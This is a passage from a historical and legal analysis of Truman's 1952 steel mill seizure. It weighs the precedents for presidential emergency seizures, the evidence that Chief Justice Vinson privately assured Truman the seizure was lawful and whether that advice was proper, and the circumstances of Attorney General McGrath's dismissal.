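| Coal mines, 1946 | War Labor Disputes Act | Yes | Formally yes, though the fighting was over | No; the 1947 ruling concerned contempt |
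| Clark's letter, 1949 | Inherent power to seek injunctions | No | Written in peacetime | There was no seizure |

The Supreme Court vacated the Montgomery Ward judgment because the dispute had become moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. A vacated judgment does not bind other courts.

### How the advisers got from practice to a forecast

The filings of May 1952 contain the fullest version of the reasoning, and the staff probably had a rougher form of it in April. Presidents had taken property in emergencies since the Civil War. Their attorneys general had defended some of the seizures, and many members of Congress had accepted them. The reasoning was that this long practice was evidence of what the Constitution allows. A steel strike during the Korean War was an emergency, so Truman could take the mills, and the courts would agree.

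The argument that past practice could give the president legal authority had support in *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld President William Howard Taft's decision to close public oil land to private claims, even though a statute had opened it. Presidents had been withdrawing public land for years, and the Court said that such usage deserved weight even when its legality was in dispute. Judge Pine had relied on Taft's later writings for a narrow view of the presidency, and Perlman used the case to point out that Taft had taken a broader view in office.

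But *Midwest Oil* concerned land that the government already owned, and Congress had let the practice continue. The steel mills belonged to private companies, and Congress had dealt with seizures repeatedly, so a president could not argue that it had consented by staying silent. Congress granted a power to seize plants in 1943, let it lapse in 1947, and refused that same year to put a new one in the Taft-Hartley Act.

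Only four of Franklin Roosevelt's twelve early seizures, those he ordered between June and November 1941, had neither a statute nor a declared war behind them. These were serious precedents, especially the first, which came with Jackson's statement, but they all came from one president within six months, just before the United States entered World War II.

Pine dismissed the whole record as "repetitive, unchallenged, illegal acts". That was too harsh, given what the Supreme Court had said about usage, but "unchallenged" was the important word. Perlman called the same acts constitutional precedent, but conceded that none of the court decisions he cited declared the president's power in the abstract. He explained that judges avoid ruling more broadly than a case requires and are reluctant to define the powers of another branch. That explanation is fair, but it undermines the advisers' forecast,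 because if the courts had been avoiding the question, the advisers could not know how the courts would answer it.

The older cases contained some language that supported seizure, but it came with conditions. In *United States v. Russell*, about three steamboats that army officers had taken during the Civil War, the Supreme Court wrote that the government could take private property in extreme emergencies. The government's lawyers thought this case alone was enough to justify the steel seizure. But the Court had also said that the emergency must not allow for delay or "a resort to any other source of supply". The Taft-Hartley Act offered Truman another way to get steel for 80 days.

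*Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852) was a stranger case to rely on, because the army officer who took the property lost. He had forced a trader to bring his wagons on a march into Mexico, where the enemy captured them. The Court accepted that an officer could take private property when the danger was urgent. But the jury had found no such danger and awarded the trader about $90,000, and the Court upheld the verdict.

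The closest earlier case involving a strike came from North Dakota. In November 1919, during a coal strike and a severe snowstorm, the governor sent in the militia to run the mines. Judge Charles Amidon refused to order the governor to return them, remarking that "rhetoric is a poor substitute for coal". Truman's staff hoped a federal judge in Washington would take much the same attitude. But Amidon was ruling on the powers of a state governor, and a higher court later vacated his decision as moot.

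Justice Black addressed the historical argument in two sentences of the Supreme Court's opinion. He wrote that even if other presidents had seized businesses to settle labor disputes, Congress had not lost its exclusive power to make the laws. Although the advisers could not have known in April that he would be so brief, they could have known that the Court was free to take that view, since it had never ruled otherwise.

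### Truman's own requests to Congress

Truman's conduct after 1949 did not fit Clark's theory very well. When the soft-coal miners struck in early 1950, he invoked the Taft-Hartley Act, which he had wanted to repeal. A Truman Library photograph shows his press secretary announcing the move on February 6, as a first step toward a court order sending 400,000 miners back to work. The government got its order, but the miners stayed out. In March Truman asked Congress for a law that would let him seize the mines, and the strike was settled before Congress acted.

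When Truman asked Congress for a law to seize the coal mines, he was not admitting that he lacked the power to act without one. He had said in 1949 that he would not mind Congress writing the power into law, and a careful president might ask for a statute to avoid a lawsuit. The Korean War had not yet begun, so his advisers could say that the emergency in 1952 was greater. The episode also gave them a good reason to distrust Taft-Hartley injunctions. Still, if Truman was sure he could seize the mines on his own authority, he had little need to wait for Congress while the country ran short of coal. A lawyer for the steel companies could fairly ask why he had needed a law for coal but not for steel.

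Truman used the Taft-Hartley Act again the following year, after the Korean War had started. Workers in copper and other nonferrous metals struck on August 27, 1951, and he sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which refused to consider it until they returned to work. He appointed a board of inquiry on August 30, and the government obtained an injunction on September 5. He seized the steel mills seven months later, under the same proclaimed emergency.

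## Did Chief Justice Vinson privately assure Truman?

Chief Justice Fred Vinson probably told Truman before the seizure that a president could lawfully take the steel mills, but neither man left a record of the conversation. The story was first published in 1982, thirty years later, and rests mainly on the word of John Snyder, Truman's Treasury secretary, who disliked Vinson. The claim that Vinson promised Truman a win at the Supreme Court has weaker support and may well be a later addition to Snyder's recollection.

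### Where the story comes from

The journalist Robert Donovan wrote in *Tumultuous Years* (1982), a history of Truman's second term, that Vinson had privately advised Truman to go ahead and had based this advice "on legal grounds". According to Donovan, when Snyder argued strongly against taking the mills, Truman answered that the chief justice had assured him a seizure would be legal and constitutional.

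Truman had died in 1972, so Snyder was the obvious source. Donovan refused to confirm this to reporters. According to the historian Robert Ferrell in *Harry S. Truman: A Life*, Donovan admitted it after Snyder died. He seems to have been keeping a promise of anonymity, which makes it unlikely that he embellished a vaguer rumor.

Still, the story passed from Vinson to Truman to Snyder to Donovan, and any of them could have changed it. Truman was arguing with a cabinet member who opposed him, so he had good reason to overstate Vinson's support. Snyder was recalling a conversation from up to thirty years earlier. Donovan paraphrased the exchange, so he did not give Truman's exact words or Vinson's. Vinson had died in September 1953 and could not confirm or deny the account.

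Margaret Truman, the president's daughter, told a similar story in her 1986 book about her mother. She wrote that Vinson assured her father that the seizure was legal and that the Supreme Court would uphold it. If she heard this at home, she counts as a second witness. But the *New York Times* printed comment on Vinson's reported advice in August 1982, so she could have learned of it from the newspapers. She also had a motive to believe the story, since it shifts some of the blame for the defeat from her father to Vinson.

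David McCullough repeated the story in his biography *Truman* (1992). Korman states as fact that Truman consulted Vinson beforehand and that Vinson told him the courts would likely uphold the seizure, but he cites only a page of McCullough. McCullough was writing ten years after Donovan about a private talk between two men who had since died, and he most likely took the story from one of the earlier books. Four writers tell the story, but they probably rely on no more than two witnesses, Snyder and possibly Margaret Truman. Neither is said to have been present when Vinson spoke.

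The claim also changed in the retelling. In Donovan's account, Vinson gives an opinion about the law. Margaret Truman adds a forecast of how the Court would rule, and Korman reports only the forecast. Writers could easily have added the forecast themselves, because people naturally assume that the Court will agree when its chief justice calls something constitutional. But Donovan, the only one of these writers known to have got the story from Snyder, did not report a forecast.

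### How close Truman and Vinson were

The best reason to believe Snyder is Truman's friendship with Vinson. Vinson was an active Democrat, and the encyclopedia entry *Vinson Court (1946–1953)* notes that he had served in all three branches of the federal government. He had been a congressman, an appeals court judge and a senior wartime official before he became Truman's Treasury secretary, and Truman made him chief justice in 1946. Korman says that Vinson often went on advising Truman privately after he joined the Court. Truman probably would not have hesitated to ask him a legal question, since he even wanted Vinson to succeed him. He urged Vinson to run for president in 1952 and promised to support him, though Vinson declined.

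*Supreme Court Law Clerks' Recollections of October Term 1951* (Hileman, Mikva and colleagues, 2008) contains the transcript of a 2007 reunion at which five men who had clerked at the Court that term compared memories. James Paul, one of Vinson's three clerks, said Truman greatly admired the chief justice's loyalty and his skill at poker. He repeated a story about a blackjack game in which Vinson needed any card below a queen to win a large pot. Truman dealt him the queen of spades. Vinson called him a son of a bitch, then added, "Excuse me, Mr. President." Paul had taken some of this from McCullough's biography, but he also had a letter Truman had written him, saying he did not know a finer man than Vinson.

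Truman and Vinson had plenty of chances to talk about steel, and a card game or a telephone call would have left no record of what they said. By late March the dispute was Truman's most urgent domestic problem. It would be odd if he had avoided the subject with a close friend who had once run the government's wage and price controls.

Vinson had also dealt with seizures. As director of economic stabilization during the Second World War, he had been prepared to take over the railroads and the mines, and he was in government when Roosevelt seized Montgomery Ward in 1944. Wilbur Lester, who worked with him at the time, said Vinson never doubted a president's duty to do whatever was necessary to preserve the country in an emergency. Truman may have wanted Vinson's advice as a former wartime official as much as his advice as chief justice, and he may not have distinguished much between the two.

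Vinson had intervened at least once for the administration when a more cautious judge would have kept quiet. During the coal case of 1947, he tried to persuade Justice Frank Murphy to vote for the government, reportedly telling him, "We've got to help the administration out of this mess." A law clerk recalled that the plea infuriated Murphy. This account is also second-hand, and lobbying a colleague is a smaller step than advising a president about a lawsuit he is about to provoke. But the account has nothing to do with Snyder or steel, and it makes Snyder's story easier to believe.

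### Truman's contact with other justices

Truman was on friendly terms with several other justices that spring. Harold Burton and Sherman Minton had sat near him in the Senate, and Abner Mikva, who clerked for Minton, said at the reunion that Truman used to call them his two lawyers. Minton had also invited Truman to lunch at the Supreme Court on April 8, which turned out to be the day of the seizure. If Truman went, he ate with some of the justices who would later rule on his order about nine hours before he signed it.

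Korman says only that the lunch was on Truman's schedule, and a president facing a national steel strike at midnight had good reason to cancel. Minton may have sent the invitation before the union set its strike date. The lunch is therefore almost no evidence that Truman got legal advice from the Court, but it suggests that nobody thought such visits strange. If Truman was willing to accept a lunch at the Court during the steel crisis, he was probably not avoiding Vinson for the sake of appearances.

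When the moderator at the reunion raised the story about Vinson, Mikva recalled that Minton had played poker at the White House some nights before the Court announced its decision. Minton told his clerks afterward that he, Vinson and Truman were upset with Burton, who did not understand how important the case was to the president. They believed that if Burton had gone along with Truman, Tom Clark would have followed. Mikva did not know whether the game came before the argument, or even before the seizure.

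The complaint helps to date the game. Nobody could have been angry with Burton over the steel case before April 8, because there was no case. The justices did not vote until May 16. If the game took place between that vote and the announcement on June 2, Truman already knew, or at least strongly suspected, that he was going to lose. But Korman describes him as shocked by the ruling. Truman may have feigned the shock, but it is more likely that Mikva, after 55 years, misremembered a conversation from after the ruling as taking place before it. His story is decent evidence that the three friends talked freely about the case at some point, but it is not evidence of what Vinson said before the seizure.

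Burton's diary contains another hint of contact between Vinson and the White House. On May 3, while the justices were discussing whether to take the case, Vinson received word that Truman would order wage increases unless the companies and the union settled by Monday. He told his colleagues only after they had agreed to hear the case. The delay was strange because the Court was also deciding whether to freeze wages. But Truman made the same threat to both sides that day, so Vinson could have learned of it without private contact with the White House.

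Truman and the justices continued to socialize after the ruling. Justice Black, who had written the Court's opinion, gave a party for Truman and the other justices to smooth things over. Truman arrived in a bad mood and eventually told Black that he didn't like his law but that the bourbon was good. Paul and Korman both tell this story but word the remark noticeably differently. People seem to have remembered the joke and reconstructed the sentence. Snyder may likewise have the gist of what Truman said about Vinson right, but it would be unwise to rely much on a particular phrase.

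### What Vinson's clerks suspected

Newton Minow and Howard Trienens, Vinson's other two clerks, suspected that he had told Truman a seizure would be legal because of how he reacted to the Court's decision in the steel case. Vinson was normally mild, and they said it was the only time they ever saw him upset. If he had privately assured a friend that the seizure would be legal, he would have had a personal reason to be angry when six colleagues ruled otherwise.

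The clerks voiced this suspicion in an interview in August 1994, after Donovan, Margaret Truman and McCullough had all published the story. In February 1975, before the story was public, Trienens had explained Vinson's strong feelings differently. He said they came from the war, when Vinson "had been the seizor", and that Vinson would have voted the same way whoever was president. Perhaps the clerks were being discreet in 1975. But they could easily have taken a new explanation for an old memory from the later books, and the 1975 explanation accounts for Vinson's feelings well enough without any secret advice.

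Other people noticed how much the case affected Vinson. Paul was watching him on May 12 as John W. Davis finished his argument for the steel companies. Davis quoted Jefferson on binding men down with the chains of the Constitution, then dabbed his eyes with a large handkerchief. Vinson's lips were moving, and Paul thought he was mouthing two short words, which Paul left his audience to guess. Time magazine reported that Vinson took an hour to read his 44-page dissent on June 2, in a voice that often rose with emotion and was sometimes heavy with sarcasm. But when he quoted Jackson's old defense of the 1941 aircraft plant seizure, the courtroom burst out laughing and Jackson joined in.

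Vinson's anger is only weak evidence that he had advised Truman, because he would probably have been upset even if he hadn't. The Court was rejecting a power that he had helped to exercise during the war. He was also failing to hold his own Court together, in a case that would humiliate a close friend.

Paul said nothing about the advice itself. He had gone through McCullough's biography before the reunion and was on the stage when the moderator asked about it, but Mikva answered and the conversation moved on. Paul probably didn't know whether the story was true. If he had known it was false, this was an obvious chance to defend his old boss, and a chief justice who gave a president this kind of advice would hardly have told a law clerk in his mid-twenties.

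### How far to trust Snyder

Snyder and Vinson disliked each other. Vinson had worked hard to keep Snyder out of jobs in the Truman administration, and regretted that Snyder succeeded him at the Treasury. Snyder told the Truman Library's interviewer that Vinson was "always trying to step forward politically", and rated him a good negotiator but a weak administrator. The story about steel fits this grudge almost too well, because in it Truman takes Vinson's wrong advice over Snyder's right advice.

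That is a good reason for caution, but I doubt the story is purely malicious, because it embarrasses Truman as well as Vinson, and Snyder had been close to Truman since their days in the Army Reserve after the First World War.

He also kept his name out of the story while he lived, so he got no public credit for opposing the seizure. He may have colored the story, but it is harder to believe he made it up.

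Snyder had the access that the story requires. In *John W. Snyder Oral History Interview, January 8, 1969*, he told Hess (1970) that he had a direct line to the White House, that very few of his appointments went through the official records, and that most of his talks with Truman took place after hours in the residence. An argument between them about steel could easily have left no trace. Snyder was fairly careful in this interview about the limits of what he knew, and at one point he labeled a story as hearsay. But he also spent a good part of it belittling Clark Clifford, Truman's former counsel, who he thought had exaggerated his own importance.

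In July 1968, John W. Snyder had a natural opening to bring up Vinson while discussing Truman's attorneys general with Hess (1970), in *Oral History Interview with John W. Snyder*. He had just described how J. Howard McGrath left the office in the first days of April 1952, and he went on to say that a president who wants to know whether he can legally take some step asks the attorney general's office for an opinion. He did not mention Truman asking the chief justice that spring.

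This omission means very little. Snyder gave at least 24 of these interviews, and even if he never mentioned the advice in any of them, he had good reason not to. He could edit the drafts, and the library opened these two transcripts to the public in September 1970, while Truman was still alive. A loyal friend would not have used them to reveal that Truman had secretly consulted the chief justice. A mention would have been far more informative than silence, because it would have shown that Snyder was telling the story more than a decade before Donovan's book.

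Truman's memoirs are a slightly better objection. He gave a detailed account of the steel case and never named Snyder among the people he consulted about a seizure. If his Treasury secretary had argued strongly against it, one might expect some sign of that in the account. But Truman was defending a decision that the Supreme Court had struck down, and he had little to gain by recalling a warning from his own cabinet. He had even less reason to expose Vinson. He did write that Vinson's dissent "hit the nail right on the head", but he could have said the same of any dissent that agreed with him.

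Ferrell also doubted the story because Truman had studied law for two years in Kansas City, which Ferrell thought was enough for him to understand that a chief justice should not be talking to him about the steel case. This is not very convincing. Truman played poker with Vinson and wanted him, then still on the Court, to run for president. There was also no steel case before April 8, so Truman could have told himself that he was only asking an old friend's opinion.

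The lack of any document from 1952 weakens the story, but one would expect a private conversation to leave no record. In 2003 Hechler, who worked for Truman at the time of the seizure, attributed it to Truman's long-held view of presidential power and did not mention Vinson, though he may never have heard about the advice. His explanation makes one popular argument for the story look weak, namely that Truman's confidence before the seizure and his shock when he lost point to a secret assurance. Truman had been saying since at least 1949 that a president had immense emergency powers, and that belief could explain both reactions.

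### What Vinson might have said

Snyder's report could stem from several different conversations. In the most modest version, Vinson spoke only in general terms, perhaps saying that a president has to keep the country running in an emergency and that earlier presidents had done so. He believed this, and when the justices met on May 16 he opened the discussion by saying, "History shows there is power." He very likely said at least this much to Truman during the steel crisis, with perhaps a nine in ten chance. The two men were so close that this would be a reasonable guess even without Snyder's report. Truman was already sure of his powers and could have taken such a remark as approval of his plan.

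Donovan's version goes further: Vinson told Truman that seizing the steel industry would be lawful. Vinson probably did say this, with a likelihood of about 60%. Snyder was in a position to hear it from Truman, and it matches the position Vinson took in the case. The match is only modest support, because Vinson's view was public by June 1952 and anyone inventing the story later would have given him the same opinion.

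If Vinson did assure Truman, his advice may have been narrower than Truman made it sound. Vinson may have told him in April that he could take the mills if he went to Congress at once. Vinson's dissent relied heavily on Truman's having reported to Congress and promised to accept its decision, and Paul stressed at the reunion that Vinson had not claimed any broad wartime power for the president. During the argument, one of Vinson's few questions let Perlman explain that Truman would abide by whatever Congress did. Truman did send Congress a message the day after the seizure, and he could easily have left out such a condition when trying to win an argument with his Treasury secretary. But this is a guess, since any competent lawyer could have suggested going to Congress.

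In the boldest version of the story, Vinson predicted that the Supreme Court would uphold the seizure. He could easily have believed this, but in early April he would have been guessing about every vote except his own. The signs of support from other justices probably all came after the seizure, when there was a case to discuss. According to Vinson's clerks, Clark told him at some point before the May conference, "If you have four, I'll be the fifth." Minton told his own clerks that he would go along with whatever the chief justice said. Even Burton, after a lunch with Vinson and four other justices a month after the seizure, felt that he was largely alone in thinking Truman had no power to seize the mills.

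Truman's behavior afterwards also fits this version less well. He was furious with Clark, and Paul recalled that Truman told Vinson he wished he had never appointed Clark. Truman does not seem to have held anything against Vinson, which is a little surprising if Vinson had wrongly told him he would win, though he may simply have blamed the justices who voted against him. The only evidence that Vinson made the prediction is Margaret Truman's account and later retellings. There is perhaps a one in four chance that he made it, and Korman should not have presented it as settled fact.

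## Was it proper for a chief justice to advise a president?

Fred Vinson probably told Truman that seizing the steel mills would be lawful. If so, Vinson acted improperly but broke no rule enforceable against him. The justices had refused as early as 1793 to give a president legal advice, and Vinson himself said that justices should confine themselves to the Court's work. But in 1952 the ethical canons did not bind the Supreme Court, and the statute on when judges should withdraw from a case left that decision mostly to Vinson.

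### The refusal of 1793

An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question that nobody has raised in a lawsuit before it. Federal courts do not give them, and the National Archives' *Letter from the Justices of the Supreme Court to President George Washington* traces that refusal to a single exchange.

In 1793 Britain and France were at war, and Washington was trying to keep the United States neutral. On July 18 his secretary of state, Thomas Jefferson, wrote to the justices for him. According to the text in The Founders' Constitution's *Article 3, Section 2, Clause 1*, Washington first wanted to know whether the public could properly have the judges' advice, and he offered to let them strike out any question they felt unable to answer. There were 29 questions on treaties and international law, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Court History*.

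In a letter reprinted by Oxford University Press (2013), Chief Justice John Jay replied on July 20 that the justices wanted to help in every way their official duties allowed. On August 8 they declined, in a letter that DocsTeach reproduces. They wrote that the three branches were meant to check each other and that the justices were "Judges of a court in the last Resort". They added that the Constitution lets a president ask the heads of departments for opinions, and that this power seemed deliberately limited to the executive branch.

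The point about the last resort applies directly to Vinson. If a trial judge gives bad advice and then rules the same way, a higher court can correct the mistake, but no higher court can correct the Supreme Court. Jay met the same objection when he was the one seeking advice. In March 1801, as governor of New York, he asked the state's judges to back him in a dispute over appointments. They refused to answer outside a lawsuit, and one of them, Judge Lewis, worried that the question might come up later in an impeachment trial.

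The justices of 1793 probably had practical motives too. Jefferson and Alexander Hamilton were bitterly divided over policy toward France, and any answer would have drawn the Court into their quarrel. Jay was not entirely consistent either, since he had privately drafted a neutrality proclamation for Hamilton that April. So from the beginning, justices gave advice as individuals that they refused to give as a court.

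### Why a private answer is worse

Advisory opinions can be proper. The Massachusetts constitution lets the governor and the legislature ask the state's highest judges for them, and the judges give written answers that anyone can read and criticize.

The steel companies had no chance to present their side to Vinson before he advised Truman. Their lawyers would have told him that Congress had provided the Taft-Hartley Act for this kind of strike and had refused in 1947 to add a power of seizure. Vinson may have known both facts, but he heard about the dispute from Truman, a friend who wanted to seize the mills. The companies also couldn't ask Vinson to withdraw from the case, because they didn't know he had given the advice.

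Private advice was risky for Truman as well. Vinson could speak only for himself, whereas a public opinion from the Court would have shown what a majority thought. Because nothing was in writing, Truman could easily forget any conditions Vinson attached. And once a judge has reassured a friend, he has a personal reason to want to be right. Clark Clifford, who was Truman's counsel before Charles Murphy, saw nothing wrong with Vinson's visits at the time. St. Clair and Gugin report that Clifford later decided such talks tie a justice, at least subconsciously, to the president's political fate and could affect the justice's votes.

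Truman had some reason to ask the chief justice. A president who wants to stay within the law should find out where the limits are before he acts, and in March 1952 nobody had yet sued. But the companies were obviously going to sue if Truman took their mills, and he could ask the Justice Department whether they would win.

### What bound a justice in 1952

The main ethical code was the Canons of Judicial Ethics, which the American Bar Association, a private body of lawyers, had adopted in 1924. Chief Justice William Howard Taft chaired the committee responsible for them. He said they were meant as a "guide and reminder to the judiciary", according to the preface to the association's *Model Code of Judicial Conduct* (1990). A state could adopt the canons for its own courts, as Florida's supreme court did in 1936, but nobody had imposed them on the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court.

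Two of the 36 canons came close to Vinson's situation. Under Canon 17, judges should not allow private arguments or interviews meant to influence their rulings unless everyone with an interest was represented. But that canon covered people trying to sway a judge, and here the judge was giving the advice. Canon 33 fits better. Under it, judges could have friends but had to be especially careful, in "pending or prospective litigation", not to create a suspicion that friendship was influencing them. A lawsuit over the steel mills was certainly prospective by the start of April.

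The bar's rules for lawyers were narrower. The version in the Supreme Court of Florida's *In Re Canons of Professional Ethics* (1936) barred a lawyer from arguing privately with a judge about a "pending cause", and none was pending before April 8. The same rules warned lawyers against giving clients "bold and confident assurances", which was sound advice for anyone Truman consulted that spring.

The recusal statute had applied to Vinson only since 1948. The earlier version covered only district judges, and Congress then extended it to all justices and judges, according to the revision notes in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013). OpenJurist's *Adams v. United States* gives the wording that applied in 1952. A justice had to withdraw if he had a "substantial interest" in the case, had been "of counsel", or was or had been a material witness. He also had to withdraw if he was so closely connected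 to a party or its lawyer that, "in his opinion", sitting would be improper.

None of these grounds clearly applied to Vinson. He had no money at stake. He was not a material witness, because the companies' case did not depend on what anyone had told Truman. One could argue that a man who tells the president a seizure is legal has acted as his counsel, but acting as counsel normally meant working as a lawyer on the case itself. Justice William Rehnquist read that ground in much the same way twenty years later, in *Laird v. Tatum*. He had been a Justice Department lawyer before joining the Court, and the people suing the government wanted him to withdraw from the case. Rehnquist wrote in his memorandum, which FindLaw reproduces, that he had never taken part in the government's handling of the lawsuit, even as an adviser, and that the ground did not apply.

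The remaining ground for disqualification was Vinson's connection to a party. The companies had sued Charles Sawyer, but the case was about Truman's order, and Truman was one of Vinson's closest friends. A stricter judge might have withdrawn for that reason alone. Under the statute, however, the decision depended only on Vinson's own opinion, which nobody could review. A law review comment, *Disqualifications for Interest of Lower Federal Court Judges*, describes recusal at the Supreme Court as each justice's personal decision and says that justices seldom record their reasons.

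When the story about Vinson broke in August 1982, the *New York Times* spoke to Bruce Murphy, a scholar who had written a book on the political activities of Justices Louis Brandeis and Felix Frankfurter. He said one could call the advice inappropriate or unwise, but not unethical, because no ethical standard governed such behavior. Murphy was right that Vinson broke no binding rule, but he went too far in saying that there was no standard. Canon 33 was one, even if nobody could enforce it against a justice, and the letter of 1793 was another. He also assumed that conduct is unethical only when a written rule forbids it, which is a strange test for a court that had written no rules for itself.

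### Frankfurter and Fortas

Many other justices had also been close to presidents. Clifford defended Vinson's visits by citing Harlan Fiske Stone's friendship with Herbert Hoover and Frankfurter's with Franklin Roosevelt.

Frankfurter joined the Court in 1939 and went on advising Roosevelt about appointments, speeches and the war. Around the beginning of 1941 he went over the draft of the Lend-Lease bill, which let Roosevelt send weapons to Britain and other countries. If somebody had challenged the act in court, Frankfurter might have had to judge a law he had helped write.

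Abe Fortas had been Lyndon Johnson's lawyer for years before Johnson put him on the Court in 1965, and he kept advising Johnson as a justice. During the Detroit riot of July 1967, he helped with Johnson's statement about sending in federal troops. This is the closer parallel to the steel seizure because it concerned what a president could do in an emergency at home. When Johnson nominated Fortas for chief justice in 1968, senators questioned him about his work for the White House, and that work became one of the reasons the nomination failed.

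Stone and Frankfurter had both been close to presidents before 1952, so Truman and Vinson had little reason to think they were doing something new. Those examples don't make the advice proper, and what Snyder described was arguably worse than Frankfurter's work on Lend-Lease or Fortas's on Detroit. Congress debated the Lend-Lease bill in public before passing it, and Fortas was helping to present a decision about troops. Vinson would have been vouching for the legality of an act likely to come before him within weeks.

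### Vinson's own standard, and the coal case

Vinson professed a stricter standard than Bruce Murphy did. In October 1948 Truman asked him to go to Moscow and talk to Stalin. According to St. Clair and Gugin, Vinson answered that justices should "stay out of all side activities". He agreed when Truman insisted, but said he would have to resign from the Court first. Truman dropped the plan after George Marshall, his secretary of state, objected.

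In private Vinson was less strict. That same year he took part in discussions about who should be Truman's running mate. In February 1952 he went to two confidential meetings about the presidential election, the second of them six weeks before the seizure. He seems to have worried mainly about public jobs that might damage the Court's reputation, and to have seen private advice to a friend differently. He could be careful about secrecy once a case was under way. On May 16, 1952, he sent the other justices a memorandum asking them to prevent leaks about their deliberations on steel, according to The Jackson List's *Supreme Court Non-Leaking Law Clerks (1952)* (2023).

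The coal case of 1946 and 1947 is more troubling because the lawsuit already existed. On December 7, 1946, with John L. Lewis's miners on strike in defiance of a court order, lawyers for the union and the government met Vinson to discuss how soon the Supreme Court could hear the case. Lewis called off the strike the same day. The columnist Drew Pearson, a friend of Vinson's, said in his broadcast the next evening that Vinson had also met Truman on December 7 and told him privately that the Court would uphold the order. Pearson said word of this had then reached the union.

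A week later Pearson took it back and said that Vinson had taken no side and had insisted only that the Court owed the country a quick hearing. Then he offered a different explanation in his column. The union's lawyers had asked for 25 days to prepare, and Attorney General Tom Clark had suggested December 16. Vinson startled them by saying he had been thinking of December 12, which left the union five days. Lewis gave up two hours later, and the Court then set the argument for January 14.

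St. Clair and Gugin call the December date a bluff and find Pearson believable because he was close to both men, though they know of no independent source. The second story is easier to believe than the first, since Pearson never withdrew it and lawyers from both sides were in the room. It is also less damaging, because the union's lawyers heard what Vinson said and could answer him. If Pearson's first broadcast was right, Vinson predicted a ruling to the president while the president's government was asking the Court for one. That would be a clearer breach than anything Snyder described, but because Pearson retracted the story, there is too little evidence to conclude that Vinson did this.

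Vinson also reportedly pleaded with Justice Frank Murphy, saying that the Court had to "help the administration". Justices often lobby each other, and no rule forbade it, but the reason he gave was wrong because it concerned Truman's difficulties rather than the law. St. Clair and Gugin doubt, probably correctly, that loyalty changed Vinson's vote, because he had long believed that the government must be able to act against threats to public order.

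### What has changed since

Congress rewrote the recusal statute in December 1974. According to the Ford Library's file on the bill, judges had interpreted the earlier "substantial interest" test in different ways. The new law, as printed by GovInfo, requires a justice to withdraw whenever "his impartiality might reasonably be questioned", so the standard is no longer the judge's own opinion. If a justice today told a president that a seizure would be lawful and the owners then sued, the justice would almost certainly have to withdraw from the case.

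However, he would still decide whether to step aside, and the owners could ask him to do so only if they found out about the conversation. The Court's first code of conduct, which all nine justices adopted in November 2023, did not solve either problem. Under the code, justices should avoid even the appearance of impropriety and not let social or political relationships influence their judgment, which plainly covers advice like Vinson's. But the U.S. Supreme Court's *Statement of the Court Regarding the Code of Conduct* (2023) said most of the rules were not new. *Supreme Court adopts ethics code after Clarence Thomas failed to disclose gifts* (Sherman, 2023) reported that the code had no means of enforcement and left compliance to each justice. Gabe Roth, who campaigns for stricter rules, pointed out in *Justices issue official code of conduct* (Howe, 2023) that it also gave the public no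 way to file a complaint.

The main change since then is software that checks for conflicts. E&E News' *Supreme Court steps up recusal checks after Alito near-miss* reported that from March 16, 2026, lawyers would have to list the stock symbols of companies involved in a case. The software compares the filings with a list of conflicts kept by each justice's chambers, according to The Dallas Express' *Supreme Court adopts automated software for ethics conflict checks*. This should catch a forgotten shareholding, but it would not catch a talk over cards unless the justice had listed it.

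A bill in Congress would go further by requiring a code of conduct, creating an ethics investigations counsel and making justices explain their recusals, according to U.S. Senator Chris Murphy's *Murphy Reintroduces Bill Requiring Supreme Court to Follow Code of Ethics* (2026). The recusal requirement would not have exposed Vinson, because he stayed on the case, but an investigator might have. At the end of October there was still no effective way to hold a justice to account, as Roth (2026) complained in *New Hampshire's Judicial Ethics System Is a Model for U.S. Supreme Court*.

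### If Vinson had stepped aside

Vinson's withdrawal would not have changed the outcome. Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton joined his dissent, so without him Truman would have lost six to two instead of six to three. The Court would also still have taken the case, because seven justices, including Vinson, voted to hear it and only four votes were needed.

A much stricter rule would not have changed the result either. If the Court had also excluded Robert Jackson and Tom Clark because they had defended presidential emergency powers as attorneys general, the vote would have been four to two, with exactly the six justices the Court needs to decide a case. There would have been less reason to exclude them, since their opinions were public and the companies' lawyers could answer them.

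Vinson's absence might have affected the dissent more. Neither Reed nor Minton was inclined to write his own opinion, though one of them probably would have done so without Vinson there. That opinion might have defended Truman more briefly and less strongly than Vinson's did.

Recusal would also have made it harder for Truman to win. With all nine justices sitting, he needed five votes and had three, so he had to win over two of the six who opposed him. With eight, he would still have needed five votes but would have had only two, because an evenly divided Court leaves the lower court's ruling in place, in this case Judge Pine's injunction. If Vinson had followed the rule that applies today, he would have recused himself because of his private assurance, and Truman would have lost the vote he could most rely on.

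## Did the dismissal of the attorney general weaken the legal advice?

The dismissal probably did little to weaken the advice Truman received before he seized the steel mills, but it may have hurt the government's defense in court. Truman forced out his attorney general, J. Howard McGrath, on April 3, 1952. By then Truman already believed he had the inherent power to act, and his staff had studied the alternatives. But McGrath's successor did not take office until May 27, so one man had to do two of the Justice Department's most senior jobs while it defended a major constitutional case.

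### How McGrath lost his job

The trouble began in 1951, when a House subcommittee was investigating corruption in the Bureau of Internal Revenue. Much of what it found pointed to Theron Lamar Caudle, head of the Justice Department's tax division. Time reported that Caudle had close social and business ties to former convicts and influence peddlers. In November Truman fired him without consulting McGrath, Caudle's boss.

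Rumors soon spread that McGrath would go next. At a news conference on December 13 (Truman Library, 1951), a reporter asked Truman whether J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, might replace McGrath. Truman said the idea was unfounded. Early in 1952 the morning papers reported that McGrath had asked in writing to leave, and Truman replied that there had been too many rumors for him to answer them all.

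Truman then told McGrath to find someone to investigate the whole government, according to CAFE, a legal news company. McGrath picked Newbold Morris, a reformer from New York City politics, who started on February 1. The arrangement was awkward because McGrath ran one of the departments under suspicion. Morris soon sent senior officials a questionnaire about their total income and outside earnings.

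On Monday, March 31, McGrath told the House subcommittee that he had not decided whether to answer the questionnaire. *The Charlotte News* reported that John Snyder, the Treasury secretary, also objected to it. On Wednesday McGrath spent 15 minutes with Truman and would not say whether he was about to resign. The same day the two men had an apparently heated exchange at the airport while waiting for the queen of the Netherlands. On Thursday McGrath fired Morris. *The Charlotte News* reported that he released the dismissal letter to the press before Morris had received it.

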